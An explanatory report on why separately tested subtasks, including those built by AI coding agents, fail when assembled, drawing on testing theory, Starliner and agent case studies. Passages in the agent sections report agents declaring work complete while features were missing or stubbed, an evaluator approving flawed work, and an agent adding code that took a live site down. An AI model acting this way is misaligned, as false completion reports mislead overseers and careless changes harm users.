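# Integration failures between separately checked subtasks of AI agents

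## Why parts that pass their own checks can fail together

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, editing files, running commands, and reading the results until it reports the task done. People give agents tasks that would take a skilled person hours or days, such as building an application, and often split these tasks into subtasks. Each subtask has its own description and success criterion, and a different agent may work on each. An integration gap occurs when every subtask meets its criterion but the assembled product does not work. Engineers knew about this problem long before AI agents existed, and computer scientists were developing a theory of it by the 1980s.

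### Why people split long tasks

The longer a task is, the less often an agent finishes it. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's review of how its own researchers use coding agents, estimates that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both rates had risen sharply since March, from 23% and 13%, but agents still completed the shorter tasks more often. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation nonprofit METR, found that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for single steps.

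*OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a typical way to split up long everyday requests. A planner turns the request into an ordered list of subtasks, so that the model has one local objective at a time. Later subtasks inherit the accumulated state of the task, but not the full record of what the earlier ones did. At the end, a "synthesizer" combines the answers and files into one product. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task means one that a newcomer with little context, such as a freelancer, could do in two hours. Without the full record, an agent with a subtask is in much the same position as that newcomer, who mostly lacks knowledge of the rest of the project.

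Splitting a task does not by itself make success more likely, as rough arithmetic on OpenAI's figures shows. Suppose a six-hour task divides into two three-hour halves, each half succeeds 46% of the time independently of the other, and both must succeed. The chance of success is then 21%, compared with 35% for doing the task in one go. Now add a check that reliably tells a good half from a bad one, and allow three attempts at each half. Each half now succeeds 84% of the time, and the pair 71%. The assumptions are crude (OpenAI's shorter tasks are not halves of its longer ones, and an agent that fails once is probably more likely to fail again), but the gain clearly comes from the check. The agent's own claim of success is a poor substitute for a check. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks complete can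 contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

Models are also better suited to work that can be checked. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, attributes the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. This training works well where a program can verify a solution and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined. A small subtask with a test attached is the kind of work a program can verify.

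There is a premise buried in the 71%, though. The sum counts the task as done whenever both halves pass.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, gives some reason to doubt that a task will succeed whenever its parts do. It reports that agents that get most individual tool calls right, or satisfy most of the constraints on a plan, frequently fail the task as a whole. Some of these failures are just compounded errors. If ten steps each succeed independently 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. An integration gap is different because the whole fails even though every part has passed its own check.

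### Checks on parts and checks on wholes

A subtask check is any test, proof or review that looks at one subtask's output alone. The most common one in software is the unit test, which runs one component in isolation on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones. An integration test runs two or more real components together across their interface. An end-to-end check tests the whole result, from the user's input to the user's output. A part's interface consists of the names, data formats, units and order of calls it exposes to other parts, along with any behaviour they rely on, even if nobody has written it down.

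Few components work alone, so a person or agent testing one in isolation has to replace the components it depends on with stand-ins. A stub is a stand-in that returns canned answers, though the word can also mean a feature left empty to be filled in later. A mock returns canned answers and also records the calls it receives.

*Composable Tests*, by the programmer Kent Beck, illustrates how few tests of the whole a careful design might need. Its example is a program with four ways of computing interest and five ways of reporting it. Testing every combination takes 20 tests. If the computing is properly separate from the reporting, ten are enough: four for the computations, five for the reports, and one that combines a computation with a report to show that the two are connected. If one agent writes the computations and another writes the reports, nine of the ten tests fall within one agent's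 subtask or the other's. The tenth belongs to neither, so it won't be written unless a third party writes it.

### Seconds and milliseconds

Suppose that a video site needs to print the length of each clip under its title. One agent, A, writes a function that works out the length from the number of frames. Another, B, writes a function that turns a duration into a label such as 3:00. In the programming language Python, with a unit test below each function:

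```python
# Agent A
def clip_length(frames, fps):
    return frames / fps

assert clip_length(4500, 25) == 180

# Agent B
def label(duration):
    seconds = int(duration // 1000)
    return f"{seconds // 60}:{seconds % 60:02d}"

assert label(180000) == "3:00"
```

Agent A's `clip_length` function divides frames by frames per second, so it returns seconds. Agent B's `label` function expects milliseconds, the unit of many timing functions in web browsers. Both functions pass their own tests. `clip_length` returns 180 for 4,500 frames at 25 frames per second, and `label` shows 180,000 milliseconds as three minutes. On the finished page, `label(clip_length(4500, 25))` passes 180 to `label`, which divides it by 1,000 and discards the fraction, so the three-minute clip appears as 0:00.

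Nothing crashes, because both functions use plain numbers and 180 is a valid number of milliseconds. Somebody would probably notice a label of 0:00. But a ten-hour recording lasts 36,000 seconds, and its label reads 0:36, which could pass for the length of a short clip. More unit tests would not have helped, because each function does exactly what its author meant.

Testing with stand-ins would not have caught the mismatch. If B had written a stub of `clip_length`, it would have returned 180,000, because B assumes the length of a three-minute clip arrives in milliseconds. If A had used a mock of `label`, it would have recorded a call with 180, as A intended. Each stand-in is based on its author's assumption about the other side, so the test can't show that the assumption is wrong.

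One more line, `assert label(clip_length(4500, 25)) == "3:00"`, takes almost no effort to write and fails immediately. But whoever writes it has to know that a clip of 4,500 frames should read 3:00 on the page, a fact about the whole task that appears in neither agent's subtask.

### What the specifications have to imply

A specification is the statement of what a part, or the whole, must do. Write S_A for the specification of part A, S_B for that of part B, and S for that of the whole. If A meets S_A and B meets S_B, the whole is sure to meet S only if S_A and S_B together imply S, given the way the parts fit together. Where A's output x becomes B's input, as in the clip example, this comes to three conditions:

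- S_A covers every input that the whole must handle.
- S_B covers every output that S_A permits.
- Whenever S_A permits the output x for some input, and S_B permits the output y for x, S permits y for that input.

The clip site fails the last of these conditions. The first part's specification, S_A, allows an output of 180 for 4,500 frames, and the second part's specification, S_B, allows 0:00 for an input of 180. But the specification for the whole task, S, does not allow 0:00 for 4,500 frames.

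All three conditions relate one specification to another, so even a mathematical proof that A meets S_A would not establish that they hold. A test establishes less than a proof because it covers only the inputs that somebody tried. A program can check conditions of this kind if someone has written formal contracts, which state precisely what a function needs and what it then guarantees.

Parts that pass their own checks can fail together when their specifications omit something both parts depend on. For example, agent A may be told to return the length of a clip and agent B to format a duration, with no unit given to either. Each agent then has to choose a unit, and they may choose differently, yet a reader who compares the two specifications will find no conflict. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same danger in long tasks for web agents, where having more dependent sub-requests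 makes it more likely that an ambiguity in the instructions carries forward and causes a chain of failures.

The specifications can also contradict each other, for example when one uses seconds and the other uses milliseconds. This is easier to find if someone compares the two documents, but agents that each have only one of them can't.

Parts can also fail together when their specifications agree, if one was tested under conditions that differ from those it will run in. Suppose that A and B both settle on seconds. B deletes the line that divides by 1,000 and discards the fraction, so the next line uses `duration` directly. B's test, `label(180) == "3:00"`, passes, but the label crashes on the page. Division in Python yields a number with a decimal point, so A's function returns 180.0, and the formatting instruction that B uses to print two digits accepts only whole numbers. A's own test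 still passes because Python treats 180.0 and 180 as equal.

Rosenblum (1997) gave a formal account of this problem in *Adequate Testing of Component-Based Software*. For a component inside a larger program, he separates the inputs that the program can send it from the rest. A test set may run every statement of the component and still miss inputs that the program uses. When a criterion such as statement coverage sorts the inputs into classes, he therefore requires the tests to include, from each class that the program uses, at least one input that the program can send. For B's repaired `label`, that would mean testing with numbers like 180.0, which would reveal the crash. The requirement would not have exposed the failure in the original pair, because B's specification makes 0:00 the right answer for `label(180)`, and that test passes.

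Finally, the subtasks may leave out a needed step. For example, both functions may be correct, but no subtask included putting the label on the page.

### Weyuker's anticomposition axiom

A test adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when a tester may stop. For example, under statement coverage, a set of tests is adequate if it runs every statement of the program at least once. Elaine Weyuker's *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (1986) set out eight axioms that a good criterion should satisfy.

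Her last axiom, anticomposition, states that there are programs P and Q and a test set T such that T is adequate for P, the outputs of P on T are adequate for Q, and T is not adequate for P;Q, the program that runs P and then runs Q on the result. Q is tested here on real outputs of P, so adequate tests of both parts can be inadequate for the combination even without an invented input like the 180,000 in B's unit test.

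Weyuker argues that adequate tests of the parts are not always enough, because joining two programs adds complexity and interactions that neither has alone. If such tests always sufficed, testers, who commonly start with the smallest modules and work up to larger assemblies, could stop after the smallest modules and never test how these fit together. She rejects that as clearly unreasonable. Her argument relies on the reader's judgement about testing more than on proof, but it is hard to find anyone who would defend stopping there.

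Weyuker also gives an example using path coverage, which requires the tests to take every route through a program. P sets x to 0 if x is below 11 and to 1 otherwise. Q leaves 0 as 0 and turns anything else into 1. The inputs 10 and 11 take both routes through P, and P's outputs, 0 and 1, take both routes through Q. Combining these routes gives four through the joined program, and the two inputs take only two of them. Weyuker points out that no input can take a route she names as missing, so a tester loses nothing by not covering it. In other programs, a missing route can matter. Suppose P negates x if it is negative, and Q answers "large" for numbers above 100 and "small" for the rest. The inputs −5 and 200 take every route through each part, but they don't show what the joined program does with −200, which a user might well type.

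The number of possible routes multiplies with each added part. If ten parts run in a row and each has two routes, the full sequence can have up to 1,024 routes, while two well-chosen inputs might be enough to check every part on its own.

Beck's reduction of 20 combinations to ten tests is compatible with her axiom, though it appears to point the other way. His reduction works if computing and reporting really are separate, and her axiom is only that some pairs of programs interact. Tests of the parts cannot show whether a given pair does.

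Statement coverage, a familiar measure of how well code has been tested, does not satisfy the axiom. If T runs every statement of P, and P's outputs run every statement of Q, then T runs every statement of P;Q. Branch coverage, which requires tests to take every branch of every decision, fails the axiom for the same reason. In the clip example, a single input of 4,500 frames at 25 a second runs every line of both functions and of the two joined, so coverage is complete even though the page shows 0:00.

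In mutation analysis, a tester makes small changes to a program and checks whether the tests can distinguish each changed version from the original. Tests that expose a change in program P may miss the same change when P is followed by program Q, because Q can produce the same final answer from P's wrong value as from the right one.

Rosenblum accepts Weyuker's axiom as true but doubts its usefulness. It covers only programs that run one after the other, which is a poor model of components that call each other. It describes the worst case, since it states only that a bad pair exists. It also assumes that a test criterion is completely satisfied, which testers rarely achieve. One might add that the axiom concerns when to stop testing, not whether programs are correct, so how often well-tested parts fail together can't be inferred from it and has to be measured.

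### Five kinds of integration gap

Five kinds of gap account for the failures described so far, and the clip site can supply an example of each.

An *interface mismatch* is an inconsistency in how two parts exchange data, such as in a name, a format, a unit or the order of calls. For example, one part might send a time in seconds while the other reads it as milliseconds.

An *inconsistent assumption* is a mismatch in what two parts assume about something they both rely on but never pass to each other. Suppose one agent writes a page that lists a user's clips and another writes a counter of total viewing time. The first leaves out clips the user has deleted and the second includes them, so the totals on the two pages disagree although every number is in the right unit.

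A *stand-in that differs from the real part* is a stub or mock that behaves differently from the real component. B's imagined `clip_length`, which returns 180,000, is an example. It also shows that one failure can belong to two kinds at once, because the units clash and the stub hides the clash.

A *missing connection* occurs when parts work separately but nothing joins them. For example, the label function exists and passes its tests, but the page never calls it. Other examples are a button with no code behind it and a stub that someone meant to replace but didn't.

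*Interference* occurs when a change made for one part breaks another. Suppose B discovers the 0:00 labels and fixes them in the wrong place, by making `clip_length` return milliseconds. The labels are now right, but the slider that lets viewers jump to a point in the clip also uses `clip_length` and expects seconds, so a three-minute clip now has a slider 50 hours long. If the slider has a test that runs the real `clip_length`, rerunning it will show a regression, a test that passed before a change and fails after it. If the test uses a stub that still returns 180, it will keep passing.

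## Two failures from before AI agents: a file transfer and a spacecraft

Weyuker's axiom states only that some programs fail to combine safely. The two engineering cases below are examples of such failures and show how a check of the whole would have caught them.

The older case comes from computer networks. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark asked which jobs a network should do itself and which it should leave to the programs that use it. Their answer became known as the end-to-end argument.

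### Copying a file between two computers

Their main example is a program that has to copy a file from the disk of computer A to the disk of computer B without damage. The copying takes five steps:

1. On A, the transfer program asks the file system to read the file from the disk.
2. The program hands the data to A's communication software, which splits it into packets.
3. The network carries the packets to B.
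4. On B, the communication software unpacks the data and passes it to the part of the transfer program that runs there.
5. That part asks B's file system to write the data to the disk.

A failing disk may return wrong data in step 1. The software on either computer may miscopy data between areas of memory, and a processor or memory fault can have the same effect. The network may lose a packet, alter it or deliver it twice, and either computer may crash partway through.

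One remedy is to strengthen each step separately, with duplicate copies, error checks and repeated attempts, until every kind of failure is rare enough. Saltzer and colleagues object that this requires correct software at every step, which is hard to achieve, and that the file transfer's programmer doesn't write all of it. Doing everything three times would also be wasteful if failures are already rare.

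They prefer a single check at the end, using a checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents that almost always changes if the contents do. A stores a checksum with the original file. After step 5, the program on B reads the copy back from its disk, computes the checksum again and sends it to A. If the two checksums match, the transfer is complete. Otherwise, the program starts again. Because B reads the copy back from the disk, the comparison can catch errors introduced by any component along the way.

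Suppose the network's designers now guarantee that every packet arrives intact. That would remove the network's own errors but leave the bad disks, the faulty copying and the crashes, so the transfer program would still need its final comparison. The guarantee would only reduce how often the program had to start again. More generally, if a function needs knowledge that only the programs at the two ends have, the system between them cannot fully provide that function. A partial version in the middle may still be worth having because it improves performance.

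### The gateway at MIT

Saltzer and colleagues had a recent real example from a network at MIT, which consisted of several local networks joined by gateways, computers that pass packets from one network to the next. The designers considered corruption during transmission the main danger, so they protected each packet with a checksum on each hop between gateways. Programmers who knew about these checksums assumed the network was reliable.

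But no checksum protected a packet while it sat in a gateway's memory. One gateway developed an intermittent fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied from its input buffer to its output buffer. The data had already passed the check on the incoming hop, and the checksum for the outgoing hop was computed after the swap, so that check passed too.

Many of an operating system's source files went through this gateway repeatedly, and some came out damaged. Their owners had to compare them with old listings by hand. If swaps occur at random at a rate of one per million bytes, a file of 50,000 bytes has about a 5% chance of damage each time it passes through, and about a 63% chance over 20 passes.

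The check on each hop correctly confirmed that the data leaving one machine had reached the next, but no check compared the data leaving a gateway with the data that had entered it.

A check at the ends must also be able to detect the fault. A checksum that only added up the bytes would give the same total after bytes were swapped, so A and B could accept a damaged file. Saltzer and colleagues therefore ask for a checksum with enough redundancy to make the chance of an undetected error negligible.

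### What checks along the way are good for

Saltzer and colleagues still see a role for the network in handling errors. In their example, the network drops one packet in every hundred. If the program can only send the whole file and check it at the end, a file of 100 packets arrives complete about 37% of the time, which is tolerable, but a file of 1,000 packets arrives complete about once in 23,000 attempts. Checking each packet and resending only the lost ones solves the problem. These early checks needn't be perfect, because the final comparison catches whatever they miss. The transfer program could also do them itself, by comparing checksums on the portion received so far.

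Subtask checks likewise improve performance, in Saltzer and colleagues' sense, by letting an agent redo the bad half of a task without losing the good half.

### What the argument assumes

The file transfer is unusually easy to check. Computer A has the original, so the correct result is known, and comparing two numbers shows whether B has it. Most software has no original, so somebody has to decide what the whole should do and write that down as a test, as with the 3:00 on the clip page.

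Retrying must also be possible and must help. Sending a file again does no harm, and the MIT gateway swapped bytes so rarely that a second attempt would usually have succeeded. But a mistake in a program's logic recurs every time. If the clip site fails its end-to-end check, running the same functions again will print 0:00 again, so someone has to find and fix the fault. The failed check doesn't show where the fault is, so checks on the parts are useful for narrowing the search.

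It can also be hard to identify the ends. A network can confirm that a message reached a computer, but the sender usually wants to know whether that computer acted on it, and only the receiving program can report that. Saltzer and colleagues compare a live telephone call with a recorded voice message. In a call, a brief dropout is better than a delay while the network resends damaged packets, since the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. Someone who plays a recording can't ask, and a short delay in storing it does no harm, so accurate delivery matters more. Saltzer and colleagues call the argument a guideline rather than an absolute rule.

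### Starliner's missed engine burn

Boeing developed the Starliner capsule under contract to NASA to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. Its first orbital flight, with nobody aboard, began on December 20, 2019, on an Atlas V rocket built by United Launch Alliance (ULA). The rocket released the capsule, as planned, on a path that fell short of orbit. The capsule was supposed to fire its own engines 31 minutes into the flight to enter orbit, but the burn did not happen on time (Burghardt, 2020, *NASA and Boeing Complete Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation*).

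Starliner's software scheduled its manoeuvres by a mission elapsed timer, which it set by reading the time from the rocket. The rocket sets the correct time for launch only in the terminal count, the last phase of the countdown. According to NASA's March 2020 update, a coding error made the capsule read the time before that phase had begun, so the timer was wrong by about 11 hours. The Space Review's *Starliner software setback* reports that John Mulholland, who managed the programme at Boeing, said the software lacked the requirement to read the time only in the terminal count.

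The capsule's timer showed that the time for the burn had passed hours earlier, so the software skipped it. A poor radio link delayed commands from controllers in Houston, but they eventually triggered the burn and got the capsule into a stable orbit. By then it had too little fuel to reach the station, and it landed in New Mexico on December 22.

The rocket worked, and the capsule's software would have fired the engines if its timer had been right. The error was an interface mismatch over when the capsule should read from the rocket. A blog post, *Starliner Clock Off By Eleven Hours* (2020), compared the error to the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter two decades earlier, in which software mixed up metric and US units.

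### Why the tests stopped too early

Boeing and ULA had tested the capsule and the rocket together. Boeing had sent electronics loaded with Starliner's flight software to ULA's site in Denver for these tests, Aerospace America reports. But the joint simulations covered only the countdown and launch, and ended when the capsule separated from the rocket. A separate test began after separation and ran through the burn, according to NASASpaceflight (2020). A simulation that begins in mid-flight needs a starting value for the timer, and the testers presumably supplied a correct one, since no one questioned the burn.

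Spaceflight Now's *Boeing says thorough testing would have caught Starliner software problems* reports that Mulholland defended the division at a briefing in February 2020. He said a simulation from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, and the team had thought it more logical to test the mission in pieces. He denied that anyone had taken shortcuts. NASASpaceflight describes this kind of division as common in the industry.

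Boeing ran no full-length test because it would have taken 25 hours, but finding this fault did not require one. Mulholland said that running the joint test "a number of minutes longer", through the burn, would have uncovered it. He said this in hindsight, but he was speaking for Boeing, which was responsible for the error and had little reason to make it look easy to catch. *NASA Shares Initial Findings from Boeing Starliner Orbital Flight Test Investigation* (2020) also states that testing could have detected the defect before the flight.

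According to Mulholland, the simulated capsule already had the wrong time when the joint test ended. Comparing its timer with the time since liftoff at that point would have caught the error without a longer run. But someone would have had to suspect the timer to add that check, and Mulholland said the team had not recognised how sensitive the mission was to it. Continuing the run to the burn would have exposed the error even if nobody suspected the timer, because the engines would have failed to fire.

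### A fault hidden by an emulator

While Starliner was in orbit, engineers searched the rest of its software for similar mistakes and found one in the sequence for returning to Earth. Before re-entry, the capsule separates from its service module, which then must fire its thrusters to move out of the way. The service module's propulsion controller relies on a "jet map" that identifies the thrusters and valves, and it needs a different map after separation. According to SpaceNews, Mulholland told reporters that the controller's interface documents mentioned only the map for the attached modules.

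The wrong map could have caused the service module to strike the capsule and damage its heat shield. Paul Hill, a member of NASA's safety advisory panel, warned of the "potential for a catastrophic spacecraft failure". Boeing at first said the likely result was unclear, but one of its executives said a day later that nothing good could come from a collision.

Boeing had tested this part of the software before the flight, but with an emulator, a simulated stand-in for the real controller, which was in New Mexico for thruster test firings. The emulator lacked the correct jet map, so the test could not reveal the problem. By the time Starliner flew, the controller was back in the laboratory. Engineers repeated the test with it, found the error and sent corrected software to the spacecraft about three hours before landing. Jim Chilton, a senior vice president at Boeing, doubted that they would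 have found the error if the timer had not failed first.

A longer test alone would not have caught this error, because the separation sequence would also have passed a simulation of the entire mission that used the same emulator. Running the parts together for long enough and using the real parts are separate requirements, and Boeing's testing failed each of them once.

### What NASA and Boeing recommended

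A joint review team from NASA and Boeing identified 61 corrective actions for the two software faults in March 2020. After it had studied the radio trouble, it added 19 more, SpaceNews reports, for a total of 80. NASA's release of July 2020, which *CST-100 Update* (2020) reprints, divides them as follows:

| Subject | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Testing and simulation | 21 |
| Requirements | 10 |
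| Process and operations | 35 |
| Software | 7 |
| Knowledge capture and hardware | 7 |

The full list is confidential, but the release gives examples. The team called for an end-to-end test before each flight, using as much of the real flight hardware as possible, and for work on any gaps in the simulators and emulators. It also wanted Boeing to check that tests covered every software requirement with several logical conditions. The missing timer rule looks like one of these requirements, since it made reading the time conditional on being in the final phase of the countdown.

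Only about a quarter of the recommendations concern testing. The largest group is about how people work, including who must take part in reviews of code and test data. Burghardt reports that NASA's programme manager also blamed insufficient oversight by the agency, perhaps because it had paid more attention to SpaceX, whose way of developing software was less familiar. An end-to-end test might have caught the missing jet map, but a careful reader of the interface documents could have caught it before anyone wrote the code.

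Before the repeat flight, Boeing ran a five-day simulation of the whole mission, largely in its software laboratory in Houston, according to SciTechDaily. The capsule docked with the station on May 21, 2022, according to NASA. This one success doesn't show how much the simulation contributed. Such a simulation also doesn't cover the whole spacecraft, since a software laboratory is poorly suited to discovering how thrusters behave in space. On the first crewed flight, in 2024, NASA identified problems in Starliner's propulsion system while the spacecraft was in orbit.

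### Gaps between steps and gaps between tests

At MIT, the fault was in a gateway's memory, between two checked steps. Starliner's timer fault fell between two test segments, because the capsule set the timer in the first segment and used it in the next. In both cases, no check tested its own starting point. The checksum on the outgoing hop treated the damaged packet as correct, and the simulation that began after separation presumably started with a correct timer.

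The damaged files at MIT reached their destination, so comparing them with the originals there would have exposed the damage. In Boeing's joint test, the simulation ended while the timer still held the wrong time, so the error never passed into the next segment. A more thorough check at the end of that segment would have missed the error, because the segment had its own timer value. Only a test that carried the timer across the boundary between segments could have caught it.

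A checksum runs on every transfer, so it can catch errors from a gateway that breaks down later, while a rehearsal before launch finds only faults that are already present and that the simulated conditions trigger. Such faults recur on every run, so a single run of the real parts can reveal them if it includes the interface where they occur and someone checks the result.

A short run across each boundary takes much less time than a full-length test and would have caught the timer error. But it misses faults whose effects appear only several segments later, such as a slow drain on fuel that leaves too little for docking.

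## Agent-built applications with missing connections and stubbed parts

Boeing tested its capsule in segments and learned in flight that the segments did not work together. The founder of SAM, a software project that AI agents mostly wrote, discovered the same kind of problem at much lower cost.

SAM is an open-source platform that runs coding agents on a customer's own cloud servers. When a user types a request into a chat box, SAM sets up a server and a workspace and starts an agent there. The founder, who directs the agents that write SAM's code, tells the story under the name Raph in *828 Tests Passed. The Feature Didn't Work*. It is one person's account of their own project, and Raph says an agent researched the code and put together much of the text.

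### The task that never arrived

SAM already let users open a workspace in a web browser and chat with an agent there. The new feature had to work unattended, with SAM starting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and sending it the user's request. The project divided the work into eight pull requests (sets of code changes reviewed before they join the main program), each with its own scope, acceptance criteria and tests. The user interface package alone had 828 passing tests, and an automated reviewer called CodeRabbit examined every pull request.

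On February 28, 2026, Raph submitted a task to the finished pipeline for the first time. SAM set up the server and the workspace, created an agent session and marked the task as in progress. After that no messages appeared, and the logs showed no errors. About half an hour later Raph opened the workspace and found Claude Code waiting for its first instruction. The code had done the following:

1. SAM's task runner, which moves each task from one stage to the next, learned that the workspace was ready.
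2. It called a function named `createAgentSessionOnNode()`.
3. That function sent a request to an endpoint, an address at which a program on the server accepts requests.
4. The program on the server stored a record of the session in its memory and did nothing else.
5. The task runner moved the task to its last stage, "running".

The server program launches Claude Code only when a web browser connects, and it expects the first instruction to come from the browser. In the older version of SAM, a person with an open browser had always supplied both the connection and the instruction. So Raph's visit to the workspace probably started the idle Claude Code that Raph found there.

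In the terms used for the clip site, this is a missing connection. The "in progress" status was misleading in a way that Saltzer and colleagues had described. It showed that a request had reached the server, but the user wanted to know whether an agent had acted on it.

### How the gap got past every check

The specification required the task's description to become the first user message in the session. One of the new parts saved the description as the first message in the chat history that the browser displays, so the finished system arguably met the requirement. But the specification included no way to send the description to Claude Code. It also relied on the existing code for starting agents to work, and that code didn't send the description to Claude Code either.

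Raph describes four of the pull requests in terms of what each one left to others:

| Pull request | What it built | Who would give the task to Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| TDF-2 | The task runner | The program on the server |
| TDF-4 | A formal description of what the server's endpoints already did | Not part of its job |
| TDF-6 | Storage of the task as a chat message | Some other part |
| TDF-8 | The display of messages | The backend |

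These assumptions read like later reconstructions rather than records of what the agents considered, but they fit the code. If TDF-4's description was accurate, it included the fact that the endpoint only registers a session. Anyone who compared that description with the task runner could have found the problem, but no subtask included the comparison.

The project's documentation made things worse. A map of the system listed the steps that followed when the server received the request. The session starts, the task description becomes the first prompt, and the agent gets to work. This was the intended design, but later readers took it for a description of the code. The function's name encouraged the same mistake. Raph thinks the gap would have been obvious if the name had been `registerAgentSession()`, though that is easier to believe in hindsight.

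CodeRabbit found real faults in every pull request, such as possible crashes and values that could be missing. But it missed the integration fault, a call that nobody had written, because it reviewed only the code that was there.

The tests had the same limit. They verified that the task runner moves through its stages, the server registers a session on request, and the interface shows progress. But no test submitted a task and waited for the agent to produce something, and none ran the task runner together with the real program on the server.

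Raph argues that AI agents make such failures more likely because they build what the specification describes without questioning what it leaves out, write so many component tests that a feature looks well covered, and don't remember earlier disappointments. Raph suggests that a human developer might have asked how Claude Code would get the prompt. This is plausible, but Raph doesn't compare agents with a human team in the post, and Boeing's engineers also built software to requirements that lacked a necessary rule.

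### The fix and the new rules

The repair took about 629 lines across 17 files. The agents added an endpoint that starts Claude Code with the task description as its first prompt. The server keeps all the agent's messages so that a browser connecting later can show them from the beginning.

Raph also added four rules to the file of instructions that the project's agents read:

- Every feature needs at least one test of the complete flow that a user sees. If a single test can't cover it, the developer writes an integration test at each boundary and records the gap.
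- Before anyone marks a feature complete, someone traces the data from the user's input to the final output and cites the code that performs each step.
- When a document claims that existing code works, someone checks by running it. Reading the code is not enough.
- A function's name must describe what the function does.

The tracing rule resembles a check that Traub, in *My 8 Agents Wrote Perfect Components*, tried on a web application for Amazon's cloud. Eight agents worked in parallel on its infrastructure, interface and backend, and their code compiled. Before deploying the application, Traub told another agent to follow the data from the user's login to the last service and check every boundary. That agent found 17 mismatches, 12 of which were settings that one part stored under one path and another part looked up under a different one. The database also had a column called `passenger_id`,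 while the backend looked for `id`. One service replied in JSON, but the program that called it tried to read XML. Three parts of the system identified the same user in three different ways.

Running the application would have revealed these faults more slowly, because the wrong column name stopped the backend from starting and a tester would have had to fix it before seeing the next fault. Reading the code along the data's path finds them together. Traub says that the review caught every bug, but he describes no separate test of the repaired application that could show what it missed. Someone reading code can also trust a misleading name, as SAM's developers did, which is why Raph's rule requires the code for each step.

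An agent can leave an app's main function untested even when its instructions require tests. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, describes a social app for which Claude Code wrote 154 end-to-end tests. His instructions asked for a test of every new behaviour that a user could see. The tests covered features such as tournaments, badges and bookmarks, but none filled in and submitted the form for a new post, which is the main thing the app's users do.

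Some tests, such as those for the like button, needed a post to exist. A helper function created one by sending a request straight to the server, bypassing the form, so the tests would have kept passing if the form had broken. Meiklejohn does not report that it did. He says the form went untested because Claude writes tests for whatever it has just built, and no session since the early days had been about posting.

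He then asked Claude to measure which server functions the tests reached. The measuring code worked, but Claude also put part of it into the production program. That part crashes unless someone builds the program with a special option, so the live site went down.

### Features that existed only on the screen

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares long projects that run over many sessions to shift work in which each new engineer remembers nothing of the previous shift. A harness is the program that gives a model instructions and tools and decides what happens next. In one trial, Anthropic asked an agent to build a copy of its chat website. Some sessions tried to build everything at once and ran out of context, leaving a half-finished feature for the next session to figure out. Later sessions saw that much of the site existed and declared the job done.

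Anthropic's remedy was to have the first session write a list of over 200 features, all marked as failing, with steps for checking each one. For the "New Chat" button, an agent had to open the main page, click the button, and verify that a new conversation appeared in the sidebar. The agent wrote these end-to-end checks before there was any code. A summary under the same title, *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, lists false positives among the problems and says that the agents used a browser to test features as a person would. It adds that they struggled with some pop-up dialogs, which the browser tool could not detect well.

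*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, March 2026) describes further trials at Anthropic. The first task, given to Claude Opus 4.5, was to build a program for making simple video games. A single agent finished in 20 minutes at a cost of $9. The result looked right, with editors for levels and characters, but when Rajasekaran started a game, the characters appeared and did not respond to any key. The connection between the code that defined the characters and the code that ran the game was broken. This run had no separately checked subtasks, so it isn't strictly an integration gap, but the user got much the same result as in SAM.

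The second run used three agents. A planner turned the one-sentence request into a specification with 16 features, a generator built them in ten stages, and an evaluator operated the running program through a browser after each stage. Before each stage, the generator and the evaluator agreed on what to test. The level editor stage had 27 criteria. If the program fell short, the generator got the evaluator's findings and tried again.

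Rajasekaran gives three of these findings, and each is a different kind of gap:

- The tool for filling a rectangle with tiles only placed tiles where the user started and stopped dragging. A function to fill the whole area existed, but releasing the mouse button did not trigger it properly. This is a missing connection.
- The delete key did nothing to a selected character. The code for the key required two variables to have values, and clicking a character set only one of them. This is an interface mismatch.
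- Reordering the frames of an animation failed. The server tries its addresses in order, and a general address for a single frame came before the address ending in `reorder`. The server therefore took the word "reorder" for a frame number and rejected the request. This is interference, since either address would have worked without the other.

The evaluator found the fault by dragging the mouse. A unit test of the function that fills a rectangle could have passed, because the function itself probably worked.

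This run took six hours and cost $200, and this time the game was playable. The comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's contribution, because the run also had a planner and a much longer specification, and Rajasekaran describes only one run of each kind. The evaluator needed a lot of work before it was useful. In early trials it would find a real problem, decide it was minor, and approve the work. It tested superficially, and even after several rounds of tuning it missed bugs in less accessible features.

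### What the evaluator cost

For the next trial, Rajasekaran used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and asked for a music production program that runs in a browser. The generator no longer worked in stages. It built the whole program, and the evaluator then tested it, for three rounds:

| Round | Building | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 h 7 min, $71.08 | 8.8 min, $3.24 |
| 2 | 1 h 2 min, $36.89 | 6.8 min, $3.09 |
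| 3 | 10.9 min, $5.88 | 9.6 min, $4.06 |

The total cost was $124.70, including 46 cents for the planner. Finding the faults in three evaluations cost $10.39, about 8% of the total. Fixing them in the second and third rounds of building, which followed the evaluator's feedback, cost much more, at $42.77.

After the first round, the evaluator praised the program's appearance but reported that several core features were only for display. Users could not drag music clips along the timeline, and the instruments had no controls, though the specification asked for both. After the second round, it reported that audio recording was still a stub, with a record button that switched on and off but did not capture sound from the microphone.

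A stub like this passes any test that only checks whether the button exists and changes when clicked. Meiklejohn found that the file meant to cover posting had 11 tests of this sort, which checked that pages appeared.

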